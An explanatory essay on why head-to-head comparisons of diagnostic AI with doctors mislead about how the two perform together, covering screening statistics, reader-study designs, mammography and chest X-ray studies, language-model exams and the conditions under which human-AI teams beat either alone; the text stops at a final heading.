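# Why comparisons of AI with human experts mislead about how the two perform together in practice

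## How diagnostic performance is measured, alone and in teams

Diagnostic AI systems take in a medical image or a written description of a patient and return a finding, such as a mark on a mammogram where there may be a tumour, a probability of lung cancer, or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists were among the first doctors to use them. Pathologists now run them on scanned tissue slides, gastroenterologists run them on live video during colonoscopy, and doctors in many fields ask large language models about cases. Researchers often test such a system by giving it and a group of doctors the same cases and reporting which scored higher.

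When an AI system outscores doctors, people may infer that care will improve when doctors use it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told the trade magazine Radiology Today that it had "seemed obvious" that human judgment and machine precision would give better results together. Most studies in radiology evaluate algorithms alone rather than in use by radiologists, as the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes, so people have had to rely heavily on this inference.

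Inferring how clinicians and an AI system will perform together from a comparison of the two conflates four quantities. *Unassisted performance* is how well clinicians do without the system. *Standalone performance* is how well the system does without a human. *Assisted performance* is how well clinicians do when they can see the system's output. *Deployed team performance* is how clinicians and the system do together with real patients in a working clinic, including workload and later illness as well as correct and incorrect decisions.

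A contest between doctors and software measures the doctors' unassisted performance and the software's standalone performance. Those two numbers do not determine assisted performance. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each find four of every five cancers. If both miss the same cancer, showing the radiologist the system's output will not help find it. If they miss different ones, the pair could in principle find all five, but only if the radiologist accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, without being told which it is. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, by accepting its errors or by missing what it misses. Automation neglect is the opposite, giving the output too little weight.

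How well clinicians perform with AI in an experiment does not establish how well they will perform with it in practice either. In a clinic, they have queues, earlier scans to compare, and mostly healthy patients. They may also change over months of using AI, for example through deskilling, which is the loss of unassisted skill after a period of working with a machine.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

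Prevalence is the share of a group that has a disease. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts the prevalence of breast cancer at about 0.5% in European programmes that screen women every two years. In an example group of 1,000 screened women with that prevalence, five have cancer. The other counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
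|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the mammogram | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| AI does not flag it | 1 | 895 | 896 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative, here 895 of 995, or about 90%. Researchers report both because a single "accuracy" figure can mislead badly when disease is rare. A reader who called all 1,000 women healthy would be right 99.5% of the time but would miss every cancer.

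A woman whose mammogram the AI has flagged wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to have cancer. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. Here it is 4 of 104, a little under 4%. It depends heavily on prevalence, as the formula given by Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, makes plain:

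positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a test set in which 500 of the 1,000 women have cancer, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 400 of the women with cancer and about 50 healthy women, so its positive predictive value rises to 89%. A doctor who accepted every flag would be right about nine times in ten on the test set, but only once in 26 times in the screening clinic.

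Most systems return a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold until the software flags the fifth cancer, and 300 healthy women now score above it. Sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to about 70%. The software is the same at both thresholds, and neither pair of figures is its "true" performance. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye-disease screening, argues that the threshold is part of the workflow's design, not a fixed technical property.

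The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold, so the two settings above are two points on one curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in a single number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 5 cancers and 995 healthy women, there are 4,975 such pairs. If the five cancers have 5, 10, 30, 80 and 290 healthy women scoring above them, then 415 pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUC is 1 − 415/4,975, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

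The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so systems can be compared without first agreeing on one. This also makes it a poor guide to performance in a clinic, which works at a single threshold. Part of the area comes from settings that no clinic would accept, such as recalling half of all healthy women.

Radiologists normally decide only whether to recall a patient, which gives a single point and not a curve. To draw a curve for a human, researchers also ask for a rating, often from 0 to 100. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans, describes a sequence in which the reader first makes the clinical decision and then gives a rating consistent with it. Sensitivity and specificity should come from the decision. Calculating them from the ratings would assume, for example, that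 a reader who rates a case at 60 would also have recalled the patient.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, researchers collect past cases with known answers and have clinicians, software or both judge them. The answers come from a reference standard: a biopsy, a laboratory test, later follow-up, or an expert panel's judgment. The FDA advises against using panel members as readers in the same study.

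Some reader studies compare clinicians against software. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, consider such comparisons of limited clinical use and describe a shift towards the multi-reader multi-case design, in which several clinicians judge many cases both with and without the AI output, and researchers measure the difference. The design needs several readers because one radiologist's results may reflect only that radiologist's habits, and many cases because results from twenty radiologists reading ten scans may mostly reflect those ten scans. The statistical analysis treats both readers and cases as samples, so that the conclusion can extend to other doctors and patients. In a fully crossed version, every reader judges every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

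The 34 studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues had a median of between five and six readers and about 160 cases. On average, roughly half the cases in a set were cancers. Researchers use such "enriched" sets because, at a prevalence of 0.5%, a random set of 160 mammograms would probably contain one cancer or none.

Each reader judges the same case twice, with and without AI, and may remember it the second time. A crossover design deals with this by splitting the cases in half. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, each reader judged half the scans with AI and half without, waited a month, and then judged the same scans with the conditions swapped. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks. In a sequential design, the reader judges each case unaided and then immediately judges it again with the AI output on screen. This matches how some products work and removes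 variation between sessions, but it can overstate the AI's benefit, because the second look gives the reader extra time and a reader who expects help may be careless on the first. The FDA suggests randomly selecting some cases for unaided reading only, and telling the reader which ones only after the unaided answer is recorded.

Even when run well, these studies are laboratory exercises. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), all FDA staff, point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that readers often see only the image, or the image plus the AI output, while a practising doctor also has the patient's history and other tests. Readers also know that their answers won't affect any patient's treatment. They may guess that disease is common in the set and call more cases positive, an effect known as context bias. *Exploration of Analysis Methods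 for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes keeping readers unaware of the prevalence as uncontroversial good practice. The lung screening researchers told their readers that the set was rich in cancers but withheld the percentage.

Monaghan and colleagues give the textbook rule that a test's sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence, though they allow exceptions. The rule is roughly right for software with a fixed threshold, provided the cancers in the test set are as hard to see as those in the clinic. It is less reliable for human readers, who have no fixed threshold. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) uses the term "laboratory effect" for the substantial difference between how radiologists perform in test-set studies and how they perform at work.

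Regulators accept the artificial setting because they mainly want to know how much difference the AI makes. US rules for several kinds of image-marking software require the maker to show that the device improves readers' performance, and Petrick and colleagues say that the studies are designed to measure this effect, not the "absolute" performance of clinicians in the real world. If the laboratory lowers scores equally with and without AI, the difference stays the same. It may not if the laboratory changes how people use the output. Accepting every flag is a good strategy when the positive predictive value is 89% but a very bad one when it is 4%, so the behavior of readers who are used to the first situation doesn't show what they would do in the second.

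### Where the AI sits in the workflow

Assisted performance also depends on who sees the output, and when. The same software can take several places:

- The AI output appears during the read. Marks or scores are on screen while the clinician looks at the image, and the clinician alone decides. Radiologists call this concurrent reading.
- The output appears after the read. The clinician commits to an answer, sees the output, and may revise. *From Tool to Teammate* carried the same choice over to language models, with one group of physicians consulting the model from the outset and another only after writing down their own assessment. The check can also come after a whole team has finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI opinion.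 If they decided against recall and the AI had flagged the case, a panel of senior readers looked again.
- The AI sorts the cases. In the mildest form it moves urgent scans up the queue. It can also set how many radiologists read each scan, or act as a gatekeeper that marks the lowest-scoring scans normal with no human read. Decision referral uses two thresholds: the software clears the lowest scores, recalls the highest, and leaves the middle to radiologists.
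- The AI replaces one of two readers. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Here the AI takes one of the two votes, and another radiologist usually arbitrates when human and AI disagree. A leaner version drops the arbitrator and recalls the woman if either vote is positive.
- The AI decides alone, for every case. Sossavi and colleagues left such arrangements out of their pooled analysis because they have no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

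An AI gatekeeper already decides alone on the scans it clears, so autonomy is partly a matter of degree. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed going further by assigning some cases to the AI, some to the radiologist and some to both, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America.

Papers use the word "standalone" in different ways. Petrick and colleagues use it to mean the device's own performance, with little or no human interpretation. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* applies it to an AI system that makes all the decisions of one radiologist in a double-reading pair. A human still reads every mammogram in that arrangement, so the results measure the performance of a team.

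### Which study measures which quantity

| Kind of study | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software run on stored cases | Standalone performance | Any human |
| AI against clinicians on stored cases | Standalone performance; unassisted performance in a laboratory | Clinicians' use of the output |
| Multi-reader multi-case study, with and without AI | Unassisted and assisted performance in a laboratory | Real consequences, full records, usual prevalence |
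| Workflow simulated on past screening records | A calculated estimate of team performance | Clinicians' reactions to the AI |
| Prospective trial in a working clinic | Deployed team performance, against a comparison group | Sites and periods outside the trial |
| Records from routine use | Deployed team performance | Often, a fair comparison group |

Simulations combine radiologists' past decisions with AI scores computed later. They are easy to mistake for trials because they may cover hundreds of thousands of real women and, like trials, report cancers found and women recalled. In several of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI "replaced" the second reader. When it disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the arbitrator's historical decision or, if there was none, the second reader's. No radiologist in such a study responded to an AI output, so the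 results cannot reflect automation bias or neglect.

Another weakness of old records is that not all the women were checked for cancer in the same way, which *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* calls differential verification. The women radiologists recalled had further tests. If the AI flags a woman they sent home, there may be no biopsy to show whether the AI was right, and researchers have to wait and see whether cancer appears later.

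Prospective studies follow patients from the start. Randomised trials use chance to decide which patients or clinicians get the AI. Colonoscopy researchers have relied on prospective designs because what the doctor finds depends on where the doctor steers the camera, and stored video cannot reproduce that steering. In breast screening, the usual outcomes are the cancer detection rate, the recall rate and the number of readings radiologists have to do. The UK committee's paper also calls for data on the types of cancer found and the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next round. These data matter because a programme could find more cancers by detecting slow-growing ones that would never have done harm, while dangerous ones continued to appear between screens.

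Such evidence is hard to gather. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that 10,000 screens yield about 50 cancers. If radiologists miss one in five, that leaves only ten missed cancers on which to judge any improvement, so a trial needs tens of thousands of women, followed for up to two years to count the interval cancers. Comparing AI with radiologists on stored images requires only the images and a few radiologists to read them.

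## Reader studies that set AI against doctors

Since 2017, several studies comparing doctors with software on stored images have shaped what people expect of medical AI. The doctors in these studies never see the software's output.

### The best-known contests

In an early study, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using a public collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays and tested it on 420 others, which four academic radiologists also labelled. No laboratory test or follow-up showed which patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored the network and each radiologist by agreement with the other radiologists' labels. They used the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that falls sharply if either is low. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, which the paper describes as "exceeding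 practicing radiologists". Both scores are low, given a maximum of 1, because the radiologists often disagreed. A network scored this way can outscore radiologists by giving the most typical answer, whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

Studies of mammography had a firmer reference standard, because a biopsy can confirm cancer. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) compared one commercial system with 101 radiologists. The researchers pooled the radiologists' readings from nine earlier studies, covering 2,652 examinations, 653 of which showed cancer, and ran the software on the same images. The software's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The software scored higher than about 61% of the radiologists, and the researchers concluded that it was comparable to an average breast radiologist.

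In January 2020, a team led by Google published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al.). The team ran its software on mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and compared the results with the decisions radiologists had made at the time (in Britain, those of the first of two readers). The researchers counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months of the British screen or 27 months of the American one. The software's false positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 1.2 percentage points in Britain and 5.7 in the United States, and its false negative rate was lower by 2.7 and 9.4 points. In a separate laboratory experiment, six radiologists read 500 of the American cases. The software's AUC was 0.740, compared with an average of 0.625 for the radiologists.

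Two months later, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) reported in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* that radiologists outperformed the best single algorithm from an open competition among teams of programmers. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, the algorithm had a specificity of 66% on American mammograms, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists, and 81% on Swedish ones, compared with 98.5%.

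The two results come from different software and hospitals, but the reference standard may also explain part of the gap. The competition counted only cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, most of which were probably visible on the mammogram. McKinney's team counted cancers that appeared two or three years later, so if a radiologist sent home a woman whose tumour was still too small to see, that counted as a miss. Software that picks up faint signs of future risk can do better than radiologists on those cases, although it is not obvious that recalling such women immediately would help them.

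*Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm* (Chen, Taib and Darker, 2023) compared a commercial AI system with 552 human readers on two rounds of PERFORMS, the quality-assurance test for people who read mammograms in the UK's National Health Service. Each round consists of 60 deliberately difficult cases. The 552 readers make up 68% of all readers in the national programme; 315 were radiologists, and most of the rest were specially trained radiographers. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the software reached 91% and 77%, according to RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023).

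### What the test set changes

Cancer was present in 29% of the breasts in the PERFORMS comparison and in a quarter of the examinations in the 101-radiologist study, but it is present in well under 1% of women screened. A positive call is therefore much less likely to be right in screening. If a reader, human or machine, has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of its positive calls are right when half the women have cancer. When 6 in 1,000 have cancer, about 5% are right, because 10,000 women yield 54 correct positive calls and 994 false ones.

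The change in prevalence affects how the AI and the doctor compare, as well as what a positive call means. Suppose the software has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and a radiologist has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Software | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, 1,000 women of whom 500 have cancer | 900 | 900 |
| Correct calls, 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer | 8,506 | 9,494 |
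| Cancers found among the 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Healthy women flagged | 1,491 | 497 |
| Chance that a positive call is right | 3.7% | 9.3% |

The software and the doctors score equally well on the test set. In the clinic, the software finds six more cancers than the doctors do and flags 994 more healthy women. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, which the test score does not measure.

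A second difference is in how the software's threshold is chosen. The near-tie on PERFORMS came from thresholds that the researchers picked to match the human average, where a score of about 3 was enough for a recall. At the developer's recommended threshold of 10.38, the software's sensitivity was 84% and its specificity 89%, so it missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than at the matched thresholds. Matching is a fair way to compare two readers, but it requires knowing which cases are cancers, and a hospital does not have that information when it installs the software. Small changes in the threshold can also matter for individual patients. One cancer in the set would be recalled at a threshold of 2.91 but missed at 3.06.

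Doctors in these contests also often lack the patient's history and earlier scans, as Louis Plesner, a Danish radiologist, has complained. In mammography, an earlier image can show that a suspicious shadow has been there unchanged for years. According to the literature review in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier mammograms raise specificity and leave sensitivity about the same. A contest without them would tend to overstate how often radiologists recall healthy women. This criticism doesn't apply to the main comparison by McKinney's team, because the radiologists had made those decisions in the clinic with earlier images and histories available, while the software had only the latest mammogram. Other contests have restricted doctors in other ways. In CAMELYON16, for example, pathologists had a time limit for reading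 slides of lymph nodes.

Scoring can also hide errors. If a study scores only whole breasts, a reader who recalls a breast because of a harmless shadow gets credit for a cancer they missed elsewhere in it. To address this problem, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, returned to PERFORMS with 1,200 mammograms and 1,258 readers and scored the location of each mark as well as the breast.

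When experts supply the reference standard, as in *CheXNet*, their errors also limit what the comparison can show. Software and doctors are both marked wrong when they correctly disagree with the panel. Better panels get more information than the software and doctors being tested, such as scans from later dates.

### How doctors read when it counts

All of this would matter less if radiologists read roughly the same way in a laboratory as they do at work. Experiments testing whether they do have had conflicting results.

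Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist read some images they had previously read in the clinic and a common set that none of the nine had seen before. On average, the original clinical decisions were significantly better than the laboratory ones, and they varied less from one radiologist to the next. This difference in variation is a problem for any study that ranks software among individual doctors. If the laboratory makes doctors' scores vary more, software with an average score will beat some doctors who would have done better in the clinic.

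Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory session where cancer was more common. They wanted to know whether experts overlook disease because it is rare, as volunteers in visual search experiments overlook rare targets. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with invented names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a Boston hospital. The system revealed that a case had been planted only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, still low enough to feel like ordinary screening. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 participating radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

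The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone who expected to find cancer.

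The two sessions differed in more than prevalence, since one was real work and the other was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder with what they believe are real patients, which would push the results the other way. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory just to bring the prevalence down to 1%. The study included only 50 cancers from a single hospital, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

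If rarity makes radiologists more reluctant to recall patients, it changes their threshold but not necessarily their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue. An earlier laboratory experiment by Gur's group supports this reading, since prevalence did not change the AUC. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed the data in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* and found that the readers' confidence ratings did shift. The results of a contest scored on AUC may therefore change less with prevalence than those of one scored on sensitivity, though a clinic still works at one threshold.

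A third experiment is more reassuring about test sets. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten Australian readers about 200 cases each that they had reported in the previous five years. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.69 to 0.73. A separate group who read the same cases twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so the artificial setting added little to readers' ordinary inconsistency. Agreement was lowest when the researchers withheld patients' earlier images.

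Sensitivity in this experiment looked somewhat higher in the tests than in the clinic, though not significantly so. Part of the difference probably came from how the test sets were chosen. The researchers aimed for half of the cancers in each set to be ones the reader had missed the first time, and some of those misses would have been slips that the reader was unlikely to repeat. Soh and colleagues also suggest that two earlier studies found higher sensitivity in the clinic because their radiologists had computer-aided marks or extra images there but not in the test.

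Laboratory studies may overstate or understate how well radiologists perform in practice, depending on what information is withheld from them and how common the disease is in the test set. If radiologists and software tie on a test set, either could still be better in practice. Correcting for this with a single adjustment seems hard, because a radiologist who misses more cancers when they are rare may also gain specificity from the earlier images that the study withheld.

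### Software on ordinary patients

Studies can also reduce the artificiality by including every consecutive patient. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) did this with 2,040 adults, median age 72, who had a chest X-ray at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. It tested four commercial tools on three problems: airspace disease (patches where fluid or infection fills the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around it). About a third of the patients had at least one. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, with a third where they disagreed, and they could look at each patient's earlier and later scans.

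The tools did well by some measures, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.88 for airspace disease and up to 0.97 for the other two conditions. But they produced more false positives than the reports that 72 radiologists had written in the course of their work. Plesner said in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* that five or six out of ten positive calls for airspace disease were wrong.

The breakdown by patient explains much of this. The tools' specificity for airspace disease was 85% to 96% on X-rays that were normal or had a single abnormality, but 27% to 69% on X-rays with four or more. Old and sick patients tend to have several things wrong with them at once, and a test set designed only to separate pneumonia from no pneumonia may contain few X-rays like theirs. The tools also missed many faint abnormalities, with a sensitivity of only 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease.

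The radiologists in this comparison had the patients' histories and earlier scans, and the tools did not. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether the tools could have replaced the radiologists' reports, but not of which would read an image better without that information. Plesner said in an RSNA release that AI was good at identifying normal chest X-rays but "should not be autonomous for making diagnoses". The study tested products on sale by 2023, and newer ones may do better.

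Breast screening records allow the same approach on a much larger scale. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran software on 249,402 ordinary Danish screenings, with thresholds set to match the first readers' average performance. The software found fewer of the cancers that the programme had detected, and more of the interval cancers, than the first readers did. Part of this pattern follows from how the two groups are defined, because the programme's radiologists had found all of the first group and none of the second.

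A later version of Google's system has gone through a similar test in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, slightly below the reader's 95.2%. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

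These figures are very different from the 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity that British readers averaged on PERFORMS. False alarms are harder to avoid on the PERFORMS cases, and the 39-month follow-up includes cancers that may not have been visible at the screen. Neither pair of figures is wrong, but someone who assumed the PERFORMS figures described British screening would expect the first reader to miss one cancer in ten and recall about one in four healthy women, when in practice that reader recalls about one in twenty.

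### General-purpose models

Each of the systems above does one job, but chatbots built on large language models can attempt any medical question. Their makers and users often judge them by examination scores. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, October 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the examinations that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists sit to enter specialist training. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly.

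García-Hidalgo also checked whether the models missed the same questions that many human candidates missed. The correlation was only 0.40, whereas a simulation that treated the models as stronger candidates for whom the same questions were difficult predicted 0.63. An examiner can infer from a person's high score that the person can probably handle other problems of similar difficulty. That inference is weaker for a model that misses different questions than people do. The models did particularly badly on questions with images, even when they were given the image.

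In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases and asked doctors and AI models to diagnose each one from the image. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Within months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 57%. The team reported this result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* and said progress was faster than many of them had expected.

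In 2026 the team released a second version with 200 cases. Models and radiologists must now rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, and may answer "I don't know", so that a confident mistake is penalized more than an admission of ignorance. The human experts scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. But these scores predate the models released in autumn 2026, and scores on the first version rose quickly, so the experts' lead may already have shrunk or disappeared.

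If a model does overtake the experts on RadLE, the result will have the same limits as the mammography contests.

### What a contest can establish

Head-to-head studies are useful for identifying systems that are not ready. If software cannot match radiologists' specificity on stored mammograms, as in the 2020 competition, a hospital has little reason to let it recall women by itself. These studies can also reveal specific weaknesses that an overall score would hide, such as the one the Danish study found for patients with several abnormalities. Because everyone is tested on the same cases, they also work well for comparing products or successive versions of one product. Yan Chen, who led the PERFORMS comparison, proposed using the test to keep checking software after installation, since its performance can drift.

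A good result is a reason to go on to the next stage of testing. In the 2026 British study, the team first tested the software on stored mammograms, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The equipment worked, but the new scores were distributed differently from those from the stored mammograms, and the threshold needed recalibration. The retrospective results had not revealed this, and the team could learn it without risk to any patient. The system from the 101-radiologist comparison went further, into a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening in which radiologists worked with its output.

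## When a human with AI can beat either alone

If a doctor sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision, the pair can do better than the AI only in cases the AI gets wrong, and worse only in cases it gets right. Two rates describe how often each happens. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs for which the doctor's final decision is right. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of the AI's right outputs for which the doctor's final decision is wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, then:

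team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the right answers the doctor leaves alone, and the second counts the errors the doctor corrects. The AI alone scores a, so the team beats it only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the doctor overrides 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors but makes 45 of its 900 right answers wrong. The team is right 885 times, or 88.5%, which is 15 fewer than if the doctor had accepted every output. If the doctor still overrode 5% of the right answers, they would have to correct more than 45% of the errors for the team to be more accurate than the AI alone.

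The AI may still have helped the doctor. If the doctor alone is right 80% of the time, working with the AI has raised that to 88.5%, and a study that compares only doctors with and without AI would find a clear benefit. But this team doesn't meet the stricter condition of *complementarity*, which requires the two together to do better than either does alone.

The minimum value of c/f also rises as the AI improves. The inequality is equivalent to c/f > a/(1 − a), and the right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right.

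| AI's accuracy | Catch rate needed if the doctor wrongly overrides 5% of right outputs | Highest false override rate allowed if the doctor catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.6% |
| 98% | Impossible | 0.6% |

A more accurate AI leaves the doctor fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake. Suppose the doctor catches 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the team scores 82%, two points better than the AI alone. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the team scores about 92%, about three points worse than the AI alone. Patients are better off with the second team than the first, but they would be better off still if the doctor accepted all of the second AI's answers.

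This assumes that the doctor's behavior stays the same. But a doctor who has seen the AI be right 98 times out of 100 may check it less carefully, which would lower both rates.

### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle the matter

Knowing a tells us how high the bar is, but not whether a given group of people will clear it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy for several different tasks. Two of them came out very differently:

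| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula implies that to reach 90% on the birds, the participants must have caught about 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overrode a right answer. To fall to 69% on the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they caught any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell whether they or the AI are wrong.

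This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since birds and hotel reviews differ in other ways. The experiment does show that a hospital can't use a system's accuracy, even if measured correctly, to predict how well its doctors will do with the system.

### Shared errors

The catch rate also depends on whether the doctor would have known the answer in the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI each give yes-or-no answers to the same 1,000 cases, and the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. The doctor makes 200 errors and the AI makes 100, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the errors fall on the same cases.

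| Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the doctor wrong | Both right | Best possible team accuracy | Share of disagreements the doctor must settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 90% | Impossible |
| 60 | 40 | 140 | 760 | 94% | More than 78% |
| 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 | 98% | More than 69% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 700 | 100% | More than 67% |

In the top row, the doctor is wrong every time the AI is wrong, so the doctor can't correct any of the AI's errors. The third row shows what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. The best possible accuracy is what the two would reach together if the doctor picked the right answer whenever they disagreed and their shared answer stood whenever they agreed.

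If the doctor instead settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, the team would score 85% in all four rows, halfway between the doctor and the AI. Less overlap raises the best possible score, but it also gives the doctor more disagreements to settle, and so more chances to be wrong.

A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image will probably make many of the same errors, because a tumour that barely shows is hard for both. They may share fewer errors when the doctor also has the patient's history, or when the two approach a case in different ways. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases found that groups of humans and AI models did better than groups of only humans or only models, because humans and models make systematically different errors. This is good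 evidence that combining human and AI diagnoses can improve accuracy, but weaker evidence that one doctor looking at one model's answer will get that improvement.

People may capture only a small part of the potential gain from working with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or answered logic questions. An AI gave them advice and explanations, but they could not reply to it. The participants captured only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with AI did worse than people without it. People varied almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgment was, so someone who did well with this AI might do badly with one that made more errors.

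The ceiling in the table holds only if the final answer has to be either the doctor's or the AI's initial answer. In a conversation, they may reach an answer that neither started with. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

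So a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the AI is the stronger of the two. But these were exam-style questions, and a radiologist usually can't ask an AI why it marked a spot on a mammogram. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would get more of these questions right, leaving fewer errors for people to fix.

### The ideal reader

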